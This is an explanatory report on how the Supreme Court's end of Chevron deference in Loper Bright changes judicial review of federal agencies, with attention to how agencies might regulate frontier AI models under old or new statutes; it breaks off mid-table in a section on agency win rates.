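# The end of Chevron deference and US agencies' discretion over technical AI questions

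## How agencies get power and how courts review it

Chevron deference was a rule of US administrative law that required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The rule dated from 1984 and ended in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The change matters for artificial intelligence because agencies mostly deal with AI under statutes that do not mention it, many of them older than today's models. When it is unclear whether such a statute covers AI, judges now decide for themselves and no longer have to accept the agency's answer because it is reasonable.

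### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has no power of its own. Congress creates agencies by statute, and they may do only what some statute allows. The Supreme Court's own phrase, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes, is that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. Lawyers call such a grant a delegation. Congress can delegate the power to write binding rules, to issue licenses, to decide individual cases or to take violators to court, and many agencies hold some mixture of these. (The Constitution limits how much Congress may hand over: the statute has to supply an "intelligible principle", meaning some guidance for the agency to follow.)

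An agency's discretion depends heavily on how Congress words its grant of power. Sometimes Congress tells an agency to define a term, which is an express delegation. For example, operators of nuclear facilities must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase Congress told the Commission to define by regulation. Other statutes use flexible words. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate certain power plant emissions if its head finds this "appropriate and necessary". Often, Congress leaves a word undefined without indicating who should define it, and Chevron deference was a rule for how courts should treat such words.

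### Making a rule, and suing over it

If Congress has given an agency power to make rules, and the agency wants to require AI developers to report safety test results, it must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The usual procedure is notice and comment, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describing the proposed rule and naming the statute that authorizes it. Anyone interested may then submit written comments. The agency must consider them, publish the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and normally wait at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. Once in effect, the rule binds the public as a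 statute would. To amend or repeal it, the agency must repeat these steps.

Agencies can sometimes avoid notice and comment. They can issue a policy statement, or an "interpretative rule" announcing how they read a statute, without asking for comments, but neither binds the public. Rules on military affairs, foreign affairs and government contracts are exempt. These exemptions are relevant to AI because the federal government buys from AI companies and also deals with them through national security powers. An agency may also skip the procedure for "good cause" if following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without prior notice, and that they cited good cause for roughly three quarters of those.

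Courts read the good cause exception narrowly. A serious threat to public safety can satisfy it, but only if the agency has documented the threat. So an agency that feared the release of a dangerous model next week could probably issue a rule quickly if it had already documented the evidence.

Section 702 of the APA lets someone challenge an agency's action only if it has caused them a legal wrong or adversely affected them, according to *Judicial Review of Agency Action* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. The Constitution also requires standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a court could remedy. A developer that has to spend money complying with an AI rule will usually have standing, but a citizen who thinks the agency regulates AI too lightly usually will not, because a worry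 that everyone shares does not count as a concrete injury. Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone. They can order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do, but it is generally easier to sue over too much regulation than over too little.

The agency's action must also be final, meaning that it ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. Press releases and non-binding guidance often fail this test, and a recommendation to the president may too. The president is not an "agency" under the APA, so nobody can use the act to sue over a presidential order itself, only over what agencies do to carry it out.

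Challengers must also sue within a time limit, which is six years by default. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the challenger is injured, not when the agency issues the rule. An AI company that does not exist yet could therefore challenge a rule issued today, unless Congress has set a different deadline for that kind of rule, as it often does.

### Law, fact and policy

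Once a case is properly in court, how much the judge may second-guess the agency depends on the issue in dispute. The APA sets out the standards in 5 U.S.C. § 706.

Whether a statute covers model weights is a question of law. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If a statute let an agency restrict the sale of dangerous "equipment", a court might have to decide whether a file of numbers is equipment. It would read the word in context, considering the rest of the statute and its history, because an experiment couldn't answer the question. Under section 706 the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law", and it owes the agency's answer no deference.

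Whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon is a question of fact. The agency might run tests, compare people working with and without the model, consult weapons experts, and make a finding. A court reviews the finding without redoing this work. If the agency made the finding in an ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, the court will set it aside only if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". If the agency held a formal hearing, which resembles a trial and is much rarer, the court asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the finding, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept it, even if another might not.

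How much risk is acceptable is a policy question. People could agree that a model makes a successful attack slightly more likely and also speeds up the work of thousands of vaccine researchers, and still disagree about whether to restrict it. More testing would not settle that disagreement. If Congress has left the choice to the agency, the court again asks only whether the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) points out that the end of Chevron did not change this part of the law.

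The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court found its reasons inadequate. The Court held that judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on considerations that Congress did not want it to weigh, overlooked an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion or agency expertise.

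This is a test of the agency's reasoning, and in practice much depends on the written record. The court looks only at the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. An agency can also lose by failing to answer a serious comment. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air pollution rule largely because the agency had probably not responded adequately to one. But an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better, so long as it explains the change and stays within its statute. Courts also sometimes defer especially to an agency's scientific and technical predictions. That could help an AI regulator a good deal, since much of the case that an unreleased model is dangerous rests on prediction.

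Real disputes mix the three kinds of question. Suppose a statute applies to any model that poses "a serious risk to national security". What "serious risk" means is a question of law, and what the model can do is a question of fact. Whether the model poses a serious risk involves both, along with some policy. The Supreme Court faced similar problems in the 1940s, when it reviewed one agency's decision that a railroad was not a coal "producer" and another's that newsboys were "employees". It deferred in both cases, reasoning that Congress had given the agency the job of applying the word to the facts. The Court was inconsistent, however, and in other cases of the time it interpreted the statute itself.

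The court also decides which kind of question it is facing, so a developer challenging an AI rule will want to argue about what the statute means, where the judge owes the agency no deference. The agency will want to argue about test results, where judges defer more.

### Chevron and Skidmore

Under Chevron deference, the agency had an advantage on questions of law too. The rule is named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Under 1977 amendments to the act, a company needed a special review before it could create or significantly alter a major stationary source of air pollution. The EPA at first held that a source could be a single piece of equipment, such as a boiler. In 1981, under President Reagan, it switched to treating a whole plant as one source, as if the plant sat under a bubble and only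 what escaped from the bubble mattered. A company could then install a new boiler without the review, as long as it cut emissions by the same amount elsewhere in the plant. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won in the court of appeals, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–0.

The justices used a two-step test that lower courts soon applied routinely. At step one, the court used the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court followed the statute, whatever the agency thought. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to step two, where it had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. In the EPA's case, the justices decided that Congress had not settled whether a "stationary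 source" was a boiler or a plant, and that the bubble was a permissible reading even though the agency had changed its position.

Chevron deference rested on the assumptions that Congress meant for the agency to fill the gap when it left a statute ambiguous, that agencies know more than judges about the programs they run, and that agencies answer to voters indirectly through the president. Under step two, courts arguably treated some questions of law almost as if they were questions of policy.

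An older and weaker doctrine comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Workers at a meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for the hours they had to wait on the premises at night in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published views on how to treat such time. The Supreme Court held that those views did not bind judges but could guide them. The weight an agency's view deserves depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, whether its reasoning is sound, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives its view the "power to persuade".

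Courts can still give an agency's reading Skidmore weight after the 2024 decision. The Supreme Court noted in that decision that an agency's reading may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An agency's view that software is "equipment" would carry more weight if the agency had held it for twenty years and could explain the engineering reasons than if it had adopted it just after a worrying model came out.

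Go back to the model weights and suppose that "equipment" has two plausible meanings, of which the agency has picked the slightly weaker one. Under Chevron deference the agency wins. Under Skidmore it wins only if it changes the judge's mind about which meaning is better. But if Congress had written "equipment, as defined by the Secretary", the agency would be in a much stronger position under either approach. The court would check that the definition stayed within the bounds of the statute and that the agency had reasoned properly, and would leave the rest alone. (For decisions of vast economic or political significance there is a further hurdle, the major questions doctrine, under which the agency needs clear authorization from Congress.)

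### Who has power over AI now

No federal agency has general statutory power over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law creating broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI, and this was still true in early December 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. In mid-November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, still treated AI regulation as something the incoming Congress might pass and the president might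 veto.

What exists instead is a collection of partial powers:

- The Commerce Department controls exports, and in June 2026 it reportedly used that power to restrict two models from the AI company Anthropic for eighteen days.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The Defense Department can shut a supplier out of its systems as a supply-chain risk.
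- The National Security Agency (NSA) helps run classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies.
- The Treasury leads work on a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws.
- The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, which, as Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* notes, covers AI products sold to consumers.
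- The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including those that run on AI.
- The Justice Department prosecutes crimes that people commit with AI, mostly under general criminal statutes.

Some of these bodies have very few resources for their task. CNN reported, in a story carried by the California television station KEYT, that CAISI had less than $15 million in annual funding and about 30 staff, and that the administration was debating whether to route testing through the NSA instead.

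Several of the jobs on the list come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and short of licensing. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause that disclaims any mandatory license or preclearance.

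The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the president has nonetheless taken control of frontier model releases without explicit statutory authority from Congress. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the order, but the text may not be all that matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Commerce imposed its June restrictions ten days after the president signed the order. The restrictions barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching the two models off for every customer. Developers would presumably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer for review. Still, a president can direct how agencies use the powers Congress has given them but cannot add to those powers by executive order, so an agency needs statutory authority to compel a developer to do something.

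## The fishing-boat case that ended Chevron deference

### Who pays for the observer

*Loper Bright* also concerned what an agency could compel a company to do. The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 governs fishing in a zone that extends about 200 nautical miles off the US coast, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, administers it. The service may require boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing the fishery. The act makes three groups pay for their observers: foreign boats, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific, where many of the country's largest fishing companies work. For the quota programs and the North Pacific, it caps the fees at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It has no provision requiring boats that fish for Atlantic herring to pay for observers.

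The service once paid for observers on herring boats. In 2020 it issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain herring boats. If the service required an observer for a trip but did not assign one at its own expense, the boat had to hire one. The service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth. Several family businesses sued, including Loper Bright Enterprises. So did the owners of two boats, the *Relentless* and the *Persistence*, which stay at sea for up to two weeks and catch whatever they find. These boats might have to carry an observer on a trip that brought in no herring.

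The companies argued that Congress had named the groups that must pay, and that herring boats were not among them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the act was not "wholly unambiguous" on this point and deferred to the service. An appeals court in Boston also ruled for the service, reasoning that businesses normally bear the cost of complying with regulations.

The Supreme Court took both cases, but only to decide whether to overrule or clarify Chevron, so it never ruled on who pays for herring observers. On June 28, 2024 it overruled Chevron by six votes to three and sent the cases back to the lower courts. (Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the three, took no part in the Loper Bright half.)

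### Roberts's argument and Kagan's replies

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on section 706 of the APA, under which the reviewing court decides all relevant questions of law. He noted that section 706 sets deferential standards for an agency's policy choices and findings of fact but none for its legal interpretations, and he inferred that Congress did not intend courts to defer on the law. Section 706 also requires courts to interpret "constitutional and statutory provisions" without distinguishing between the two, and courts do not defer to agencies on the Constitution. Roberts concluded that the section codified an understanding of the judge's job that went back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803).

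Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, pointed out that section 706 doesn't tell judges to start from scratch on questions of law either. She argued that a judge who finds an agency's reading reasonable, and therefore lawful, has still decided a question of law. She also noted that both sides accepted that section 706 restated the law as of 1946, and that the Court had deferred to agencies in the 1940s in the coal "producer" and newsboy cases. Even if the Court deferred only some of the time, she argued, a statute that restated existing practice could hardly have outlawed part of it. Roberts answered that those cases applied a word to particular facts. Kagan thought this distinction made no sense in practice, because people work out what "employee" means largely by deciding whether newsboys and others are employees.

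Kagan seems to have the stronger argument on the text alone. Roberts conceded in a footnote that section 706 does not expressly require judges to decide legal questions afresh, and argued instead that some things go without saying. His case depends more on the history, which is mixed, and on his view of what interpretation is than on the text.

In that view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. Roberts wrote that judges have to find that meaning in cases that involve no agency, even when the words are hard to interpret. An agency's involvement doesn't change what the words mean. Courts therefore can't accept a reading just because it is reasonable, since "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

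Kagan replied with examples. The Food and Drug Administration regulates biological products, which by statute include any "protein". Proteins are chains of amino acids, and so are alpha amino acid polymers. The question is whether such a polymer counts as a protein if it has no specific, defined sequence. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident answering, and added that they would first have to ask what an alpha amino acid polymer was. The Endangered Species Act protects "distinct" populations of a species. Washington State's western gray squirrels live apart from others of their species but differ little from them genetically. Whether they are distinct depends on how much weight geography and genes should each get, and a dictionary definition does little to settle that. Congress has also ordered agencies to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, which requires deciding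 how many aircraft may fly over it, and when. In Kagan's view, Congress had not chosen an answer to any of these questions, so there was no single meaning for a judge to discover.

Roberts's opinion is weaker for not working through the examples. It is hard to believe that the best meaning of "natural quiet" specifies a number of flights per day. He might have answered that some of these terms grant agencies discretion, which courts must still respect.

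Roberts rejected the assumption that every ambiguity in a statute gives the agency power to interpret the law. Congress may leave a word unclear because it failed to foresee a question or could not settle it, and neither shows that it wanted the agency to decide. Roberts quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 1989 that an ambiguity "is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power". He also thought Chevron was unworkable. Judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be to count as ambiguous, and the Supreme Court had added so many exceptions that it had not itself deferred under Chevron since 2016.

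Kagan agreed that an ambiguity is not always a deliberate grant of power to an agency. But she argued that Congress knows its statutes will have gaps, so courts need a default rule about who fills them, and she thought Congress would usually prefer the agency. Courts use similar presumptions, for example that a US statute applies only inside the United States. Congress could have overridden the Chevron presumption in any statute, and in forty years it had done so only twice that she knew of. She also cited research that found less partisan disagreement among judges when they used the Chevron test. Roberts found this unsurprising because the test favors agencies, so judges who reach its second step will tend to agree that the agency wins.

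The decision left in place earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including the one about boilers and plants. Kagan, however, expected judges who disliked an old ruling to find some excuse for overturning it.

Two members of the majority wrote separately. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Chevron deference violated the Constitution as well as the APA, because it transferred judges' power to the executive branch. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote mostly about precedent, which he thought should not protect a rule that favored the government in court. Gorsuch shared some of Thomas's constitutional concerns, but the majority opinion rests on the APA alone. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era*, Thomas Berry, who co-wrote a brief against Chevron for the Cato Institute, points out that nothing in that opinion prevents Congress from amending the APA to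 restore Chevron deference. Congress could presumably also do this for a single statute, such as an AI law. Justice Thomas would vote to strike down such a provision and Gorsuch might, but it is unclear how the other four members of the majority would vote.

### Whether judges can handle technical questions

Roberts's discussion of expertise is probably the part of the opinion that matters most for AI. The government had argued that Congress must want agencies to resolve ambiguities because agencies understand the subject. Roberts replied that Chevron covered every kind of ambiguity, including those on which an agency had no special knowledge. He added that even if a question is technical, it doesn't follow that Congress took it away from the courts. "Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions," he wrote, and courts had done so before Chevron was decided in 1984. Gorsuch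 added that the Supreme Court had recently resolved an intricate dispute over Medicare payments without relying on Chevron.

Roberts also argued that judges have help with such questions. The parties and the outside groups that file briefs know the subject. The agency can present its own experience, and the court can still give the agency's view weight under Skidmore. If Congress dislikes the court's answer, it can change the statute.

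The Supreme Court majority wrote that agencies have "no special competence" in resolving statutory ambiguities, but that courts do. Kagan called this "malarkey". She argued that judges reached Chevron's second step only after the ordinary legal tools had failed to settle a statute's meaning, and that the remaining question called for scientific knowledge, long experience with a program, or a choice between competing goals. An agency can also investigate in ways that a court can't. For example, Medicare adjusts its payments to hospitals for wage levels in their "geographic area", which could mean a city, a county or a metropolitan area. The health department can calculate what hospitals would receive under each definition and ask them which makes sense.

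Roberts is probably right that good briefs can teach a judge a great deal. A judge can follow an explanation of how training works without being able to train a model. But Kagan's objection is largely about what remains to be decided after the explanation. A judge could learn everything about squirrel genetics and still have to choose how much genes should count. An agency's experts have leanings too, so their choice is not automatically better. Judges also make plain mistakes. In *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Quinn (2024) notes that Gorsuch had recently confused nitrogen oxide, a pollutant, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, five times in one opinion. The Court had to issue a correction.

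Near the end of her dissent, Kagan listed areas in which she expected judges to play "a commanding role", and asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She had also raised AI at oral argument in January 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations*, she expected AI to be the next big subject of legislation and remarked that Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on AI. If Congress can't see that far ahead, any AI statute will have gaps, however carefully it is drafted.

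### What Congress can still hand to an agency

Congress can fill some of those gaps in advance by giving the agency discretion. When the best reading of a statute is that it does this, Roberts wrote, courts must respect the grant. He described three forms:

- **Defining a term.** A federal wage law exempts some workers who provide "companionship services" to people who are old or infirm, and leaves it to the Secretary of Labor to define that phrase by regulation.
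- **Filling up the details.** Congress sets up a scheme and empowers an agency to write the rules that make it work. The phrase comes from a Supreme Court case of 1825.
- **Flexible words.** Congress tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", which leaves it room to choose.

An AI statute could use all of them by letting an agency define "frontier model", write the details of a testing program, and require "reasonable" security for model weights. A court would still decide how far each grant of authority extends and whether the Constitution permits it.

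Kagan doubted that this would be any easier to apply than Chevron. She predicted that judges who used to argue about what was ambiguous would now argue about how much respect Skidmore requires, and that working out what each statute delegates would also be complicated. Justice Antonin Scalia had once defended Chevron because it replaced a statute-by-statute search for delegations, which he called "a font of uncertainty and litigation". An instruction to define a term is easy to recognize as a delegation, but flexible words are harder to classify. "Appropriate" is on Roberts's list, while "distinct", in the squirrel case, might or might not qualify. Roberts gave no test for deciding which words delegate authority beyond asking for the best reading of the statute.

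### Is a fine-tuned copy a "new model"?

Suppose a statute requires developers to test each "new model" for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and lets an agency make rules to implement that requirement. A developer fine-tunes a model it has already tested, training it further on a smaller set of data so that it can help chemists. The developer releases the fine-tuned model without testing it again. The agency has adopted a rule that treats a fine-tuned copy as a new model, so it fines the developer, and the developer sues.

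Both sides have a decent argument. The developer compares the copy to an old car with new tires, and notes that another section of the act mentions "modified models", which suggests that Congress knew the difference. The agency replies that the copy has different weights and may behave differently, and that Congress required tests because nobody can tell how a model will behave without testing it.

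Under Chevron deference, the judge would first have asked whether Congress had settled the question. If she thought the words "modified models" settled it, the developer would have won, whatever the agency's experts believed. If she found the act ambiguous, the agency's reading would only have had to be permissible, which it surely is. The agency would have won even if she thought the developer's reading was better. A later administration could then have exempted fine-tuned copies, and judges would have had to accept that too. An agency could also depart from a court's earlier reading of a statute, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

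Under Skidmore, the judge decides the meaning herself, but she gives the agency's reading more weight if the agency studied the matter carefully and has held the same view all along. If the agency has tested two hundred fine-tuned copies and found that many will help with weapons when the originals refused, that would be good evidence that fine-tuned copies can be dangerous, but weaker evidence of what Congress meant by "new". If the judge prefers the developer's reading, the agency loses, and if the higher courts agree, that reading is fixed. If developers later start building their most capable models by fine-tuning old ones, the agency could not change its rule to cover them, and Congress would have to amend the act.

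Suppose Congress had instead written "new model, as the agency defines that term by rule". With this express delegation, the agency decides whether fine-tuned copies count. The judge checks that the definition stays within the limits of the delegation, so one that covered an unchanged model with a new name would probably fail. She also checks the agency's reasoning. The agency might have to explain why a copy trained for an hour on customer service transcripts needs the same tests as one trained for months on chemistry. The agency's two hundred tests matter much more here, because they bear directly on whether its choice was reasonable. If the technology changes, the agency can revise the definition through another round of notice and comment.

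### Judge Randolph's objection

In that example the words "as the agency defines" make the delegation obvious. Where Congress is less direct, judges can disagree about whether it delegated authority at all. They did so in *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), a case in the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that had ruled against the herring companies. Under a Labor Board rule, a company taking over a business must bargain with the existing union for up to a year, even if most of the workers no longer support it. The court upheld the rule as reasonable in early 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Loper Bright*. In July 2026 Judge Neomi Rao held for the majority that the rule violated the workers' statutory right to choose who represents them, and that the Board had no power to suspend that right, however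 sensible the policy. Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, arguing that the labor act gives the Board the main responsibility for national labor policy, and that this grant predates Chevron and survives its end.

Randolph also argued, in a footnote, that the Supreme Court had erred in *Loper Bright*. In much of his opinion, Roberts criticizes the Chevron Court for ignoring section 706 of the APA. But Chevron was a Clean Air Act case, Randolph wrote, and that act has its own rules for judicial review, which replace section 706. On this account, the justices had no reason to apply section 706 in 1984, and the error came later, when courts used the Chevron test in cases that section 706 did govern.

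The law professor Jonathan Adler replied within days in the magazine Reason. He cited another law professor, John Duffy, who had found that the special review rules then covered only fourteen listed kinds of EPA action, and that the rule in Chevron was not one of them. The EPA had reached the same conclusion in 1981, when it issued the rule. If Duffy is right, section 706 applied to Chevron after all. Adler also thought it mattered little whether it did, because courts had long used Chevron deference in APA cases and the Supreme Court had to decide whether that was lawful. *The Hospital Menonita Dissent Demonstrates Why Loper Bright Must be Constitutionalized*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, argues instead that Loper Bright should have a basis in the Constitution, which would presumably make arguments about section 706 irrelevant.

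Adler's second point seems enough to answer the footnote, but the reach of section 706 still has some practical importance. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act?* notes that several major statutes, including the labor act, provide for review of some agency decisions outside the APA and lack the wording Roberts relied on. The D.C. Circuit majority applied *Loper Bright* to the labor act anyway. If Congress gave an AI statute its own review provision, it could avoid this dispute by specifying how much judges should defer.

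### What commentators predicted for AI in 2024

Predictions from 2024 were guesses about how judges would use the decision. A month before the decision, Bullock (2024) forecast in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* a dramatic effect on agencies' ability to regulate in several important areas. The Future of Privacy Forum expected technology laws to become harder to draft, since they would have to be both flexible enough to last and specific enough to leave few ambiguities.

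Quinn thought AI might be the field that the decision affected most. One of the report's examples is a 2024 bill that would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems. Under that bill, a judge might have had to decide whether a drone is an "artificial intelligence system" if it uses a language model only to relay information to its operator. Quinn feared that a wrong answer could let a company sell such systems to China or Russia without a license. The report also predicted that judges would miss the difference between minor and substantial technical changes, making some rules too narrow and others too broad. It proposed that Congress require courts to defer to agencies on a few subjects that bewilder most people, with AI at the top of the list.

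Judges still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices that Congress has left to them, so Quinn's claim that agencies would need technical arguments persuasive enough to justify every regulation they impose overstates the change. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious in December 2024, expecting the main effect in the lower courts, which had kept using Chevron until it was overruled. It also thought that agencies' losses might be limited if judges gave their views more weight under Skidmore or more readily found that Congress had delegated authority to them.

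It was also unclear how the ruling would affect the government's existing work on AI. Matt Mittlesteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, told FedScoop that some parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI seemed to have support in statute, including the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. For many other parts, it was hard to tell whether the ruling would matter.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, agreed with the ruling but had doubts about its consequences. In Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, he predicted that the effect would take years to appear and might be smaller than others expected. He thought judges would interpret laws unevenly, and noted that the Supreme Court had repeatedly avoided deciding hard cases about the internet. He also worried that agencies would turn to guidance and informal requests, which courts rarely review. Commerce officials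 might email a developer suggesting that it change a safety practice or hold back a model until after an election, and probably only the developer could sue. By 2026 the federal government was testing frontier models under voluntary agreements. It might well have done so even if Chevron had survived, because no statute lets an agency demand such tests.

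## What courts have done since 2024

### Net neutrality

A dispute about broadband is the clearest example so far of what changed when Chevron deference ended. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose such rules in full only if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act. Companies that sell a telecommunications service are common carriers, like telephone companies, and must serve everyone on reasonable terms. If broadband is an "information service", the FCC has much less power to regulate it.

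Congress defined "telecommunications service" and "information service" in 1996, when most home users reached the internet by dial-up. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing without changing it. An information service offers a "capability" for functions such as storing, retrieving or processing information via telecommunications. Broadband fits both definitions fairly well, since it carries data unchanged and people buy it to retrieve information.

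For two decades, the FCC's classification of broadband depended largely on who was president. *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* (2025), a memo by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the reversals. The FCC classified cable broadband as an "information service" in 2002, and the Supreme Court deferred to it in 2005. Under President Obama, the FCC switched to "telecommunications service", and the D.C. Circuit deferred to that in 2016. The FCC switched back under the first Trump administration, and the D.C. Circuit deferred again in 2019. In 2024, under President Biden, the FCC returned to "telecommunications service". Congress did not change the definitions during this period. The courts could uphold both classifications because Chevron required only that an agency's reading be permissible.

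Industry groups challenged the FCC's 2024 order in several appeals courts, and a lottery sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit, which no longer had to defer to the agency. On January 2, 2025, the court held that broadband providers "offer only an 'information service'" (quoted in Free State Foundation, *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order*, 2025) and that the FCC therefore had no authority for its rules. The FCC had argued that websites and apps are the information services, and that a broadband provider just carries traffic to and from them. The court answered that a provider meets the definition because it at least gives customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere.

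The ruling made no immediate difference to customers because the 2024 order had never taken effect, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out. But according to Inside Global Tech (2025), the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. Under Chevron, the next Democratic administration could have reversed the FCC's position again.

In August 2025, the advocacy groups that had defended the order announced that they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. But Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) quotes a press release in which Andrew Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of the groups, said that the ruling conflicted with those of two other appeals courts and that the groups expected to bring the issue to the justices in a later case. Davis Polk expects such conflicts to become more common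 now that each appeals court must find the best reading of a statute itself. Chevron had tended to prevent them because courts across the country could all accept the agency's answer. The end of deference therefore probably makes the law more stable from one president to the next, but less uniform across the country until the Supreme Court resolves the conflicts.

An AI statute could have the same problem. If Congress defined "frontier model" in 2027, judges in 2050 might be applying that definition to systems that fit it poorly, as broadband does definitions from the dial-up era.

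### How often agencies win

To judge how often agencies now lose, most people use a 2017 study by law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker as a baseline. The study covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013 in decisions that cited Chevron. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when the court applied the Chevron test, 56 percent under Skidmore, and 38.5 percent when the court gave the agency no deference. Bressman (2024) notes that the courts stopped at step one in 30 percent of the cases because they found the statute's meaning clear. Agencies won about 39 percent of those cases and about 94 percent of the cases that reached step two.

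Judges seem to have become less deferential well before 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a survey of appeals court cases from 2020 and 2021. Roughly 40 percent ended at step one of the *Chevron* test, and agencies won only about a third of those. *The Chevron Ball Ended at Midnight, but the Circuits are Still Two-Stepping* (McKinney) also reported that appeals courts still used the test regularly but less consistently than before. Comparing today's win rates with those of 2003 to 2013 therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of *Loper Bright*.

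*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) was the first count of rulings after the *Loper Bright* decision. It covers the six months to December 27, 2024, when courts cited the decision more than 400 times. Craig included all the citing cases from state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and the federal appeals courts (111), plus 121 federal district court cases that the legal database Westlaw classed as engaging seriously with the decision. The lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time. They upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60 percent of the time.

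The 84 percent figure is alarming for anyone who hopes to regulate AI by writing rules, though the rules behind it were not typical. Many came from the last year of the Biden administration, and opponents had sued quickly, often in courts they expected to be friendly. Several courts ruled on the same Education Department rule, which extended a ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, so one unpopular rule could produce several losses. Craig thought many of the rules would have been vulnerable under Chevron too, but that it was worth watching whether courts would hamper attempts to apply twentieth-century statutes to new problems.

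The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors regulation, looked at a longer period. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower court cases from the first 14 months that applied at least some part of the new approach. They counted a win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of its statute, even if it struck down the rule for some other reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57 percent. Goodwin and Holm also sorted the cases by the issue that decided them:

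| What decided the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling made under Chevron | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
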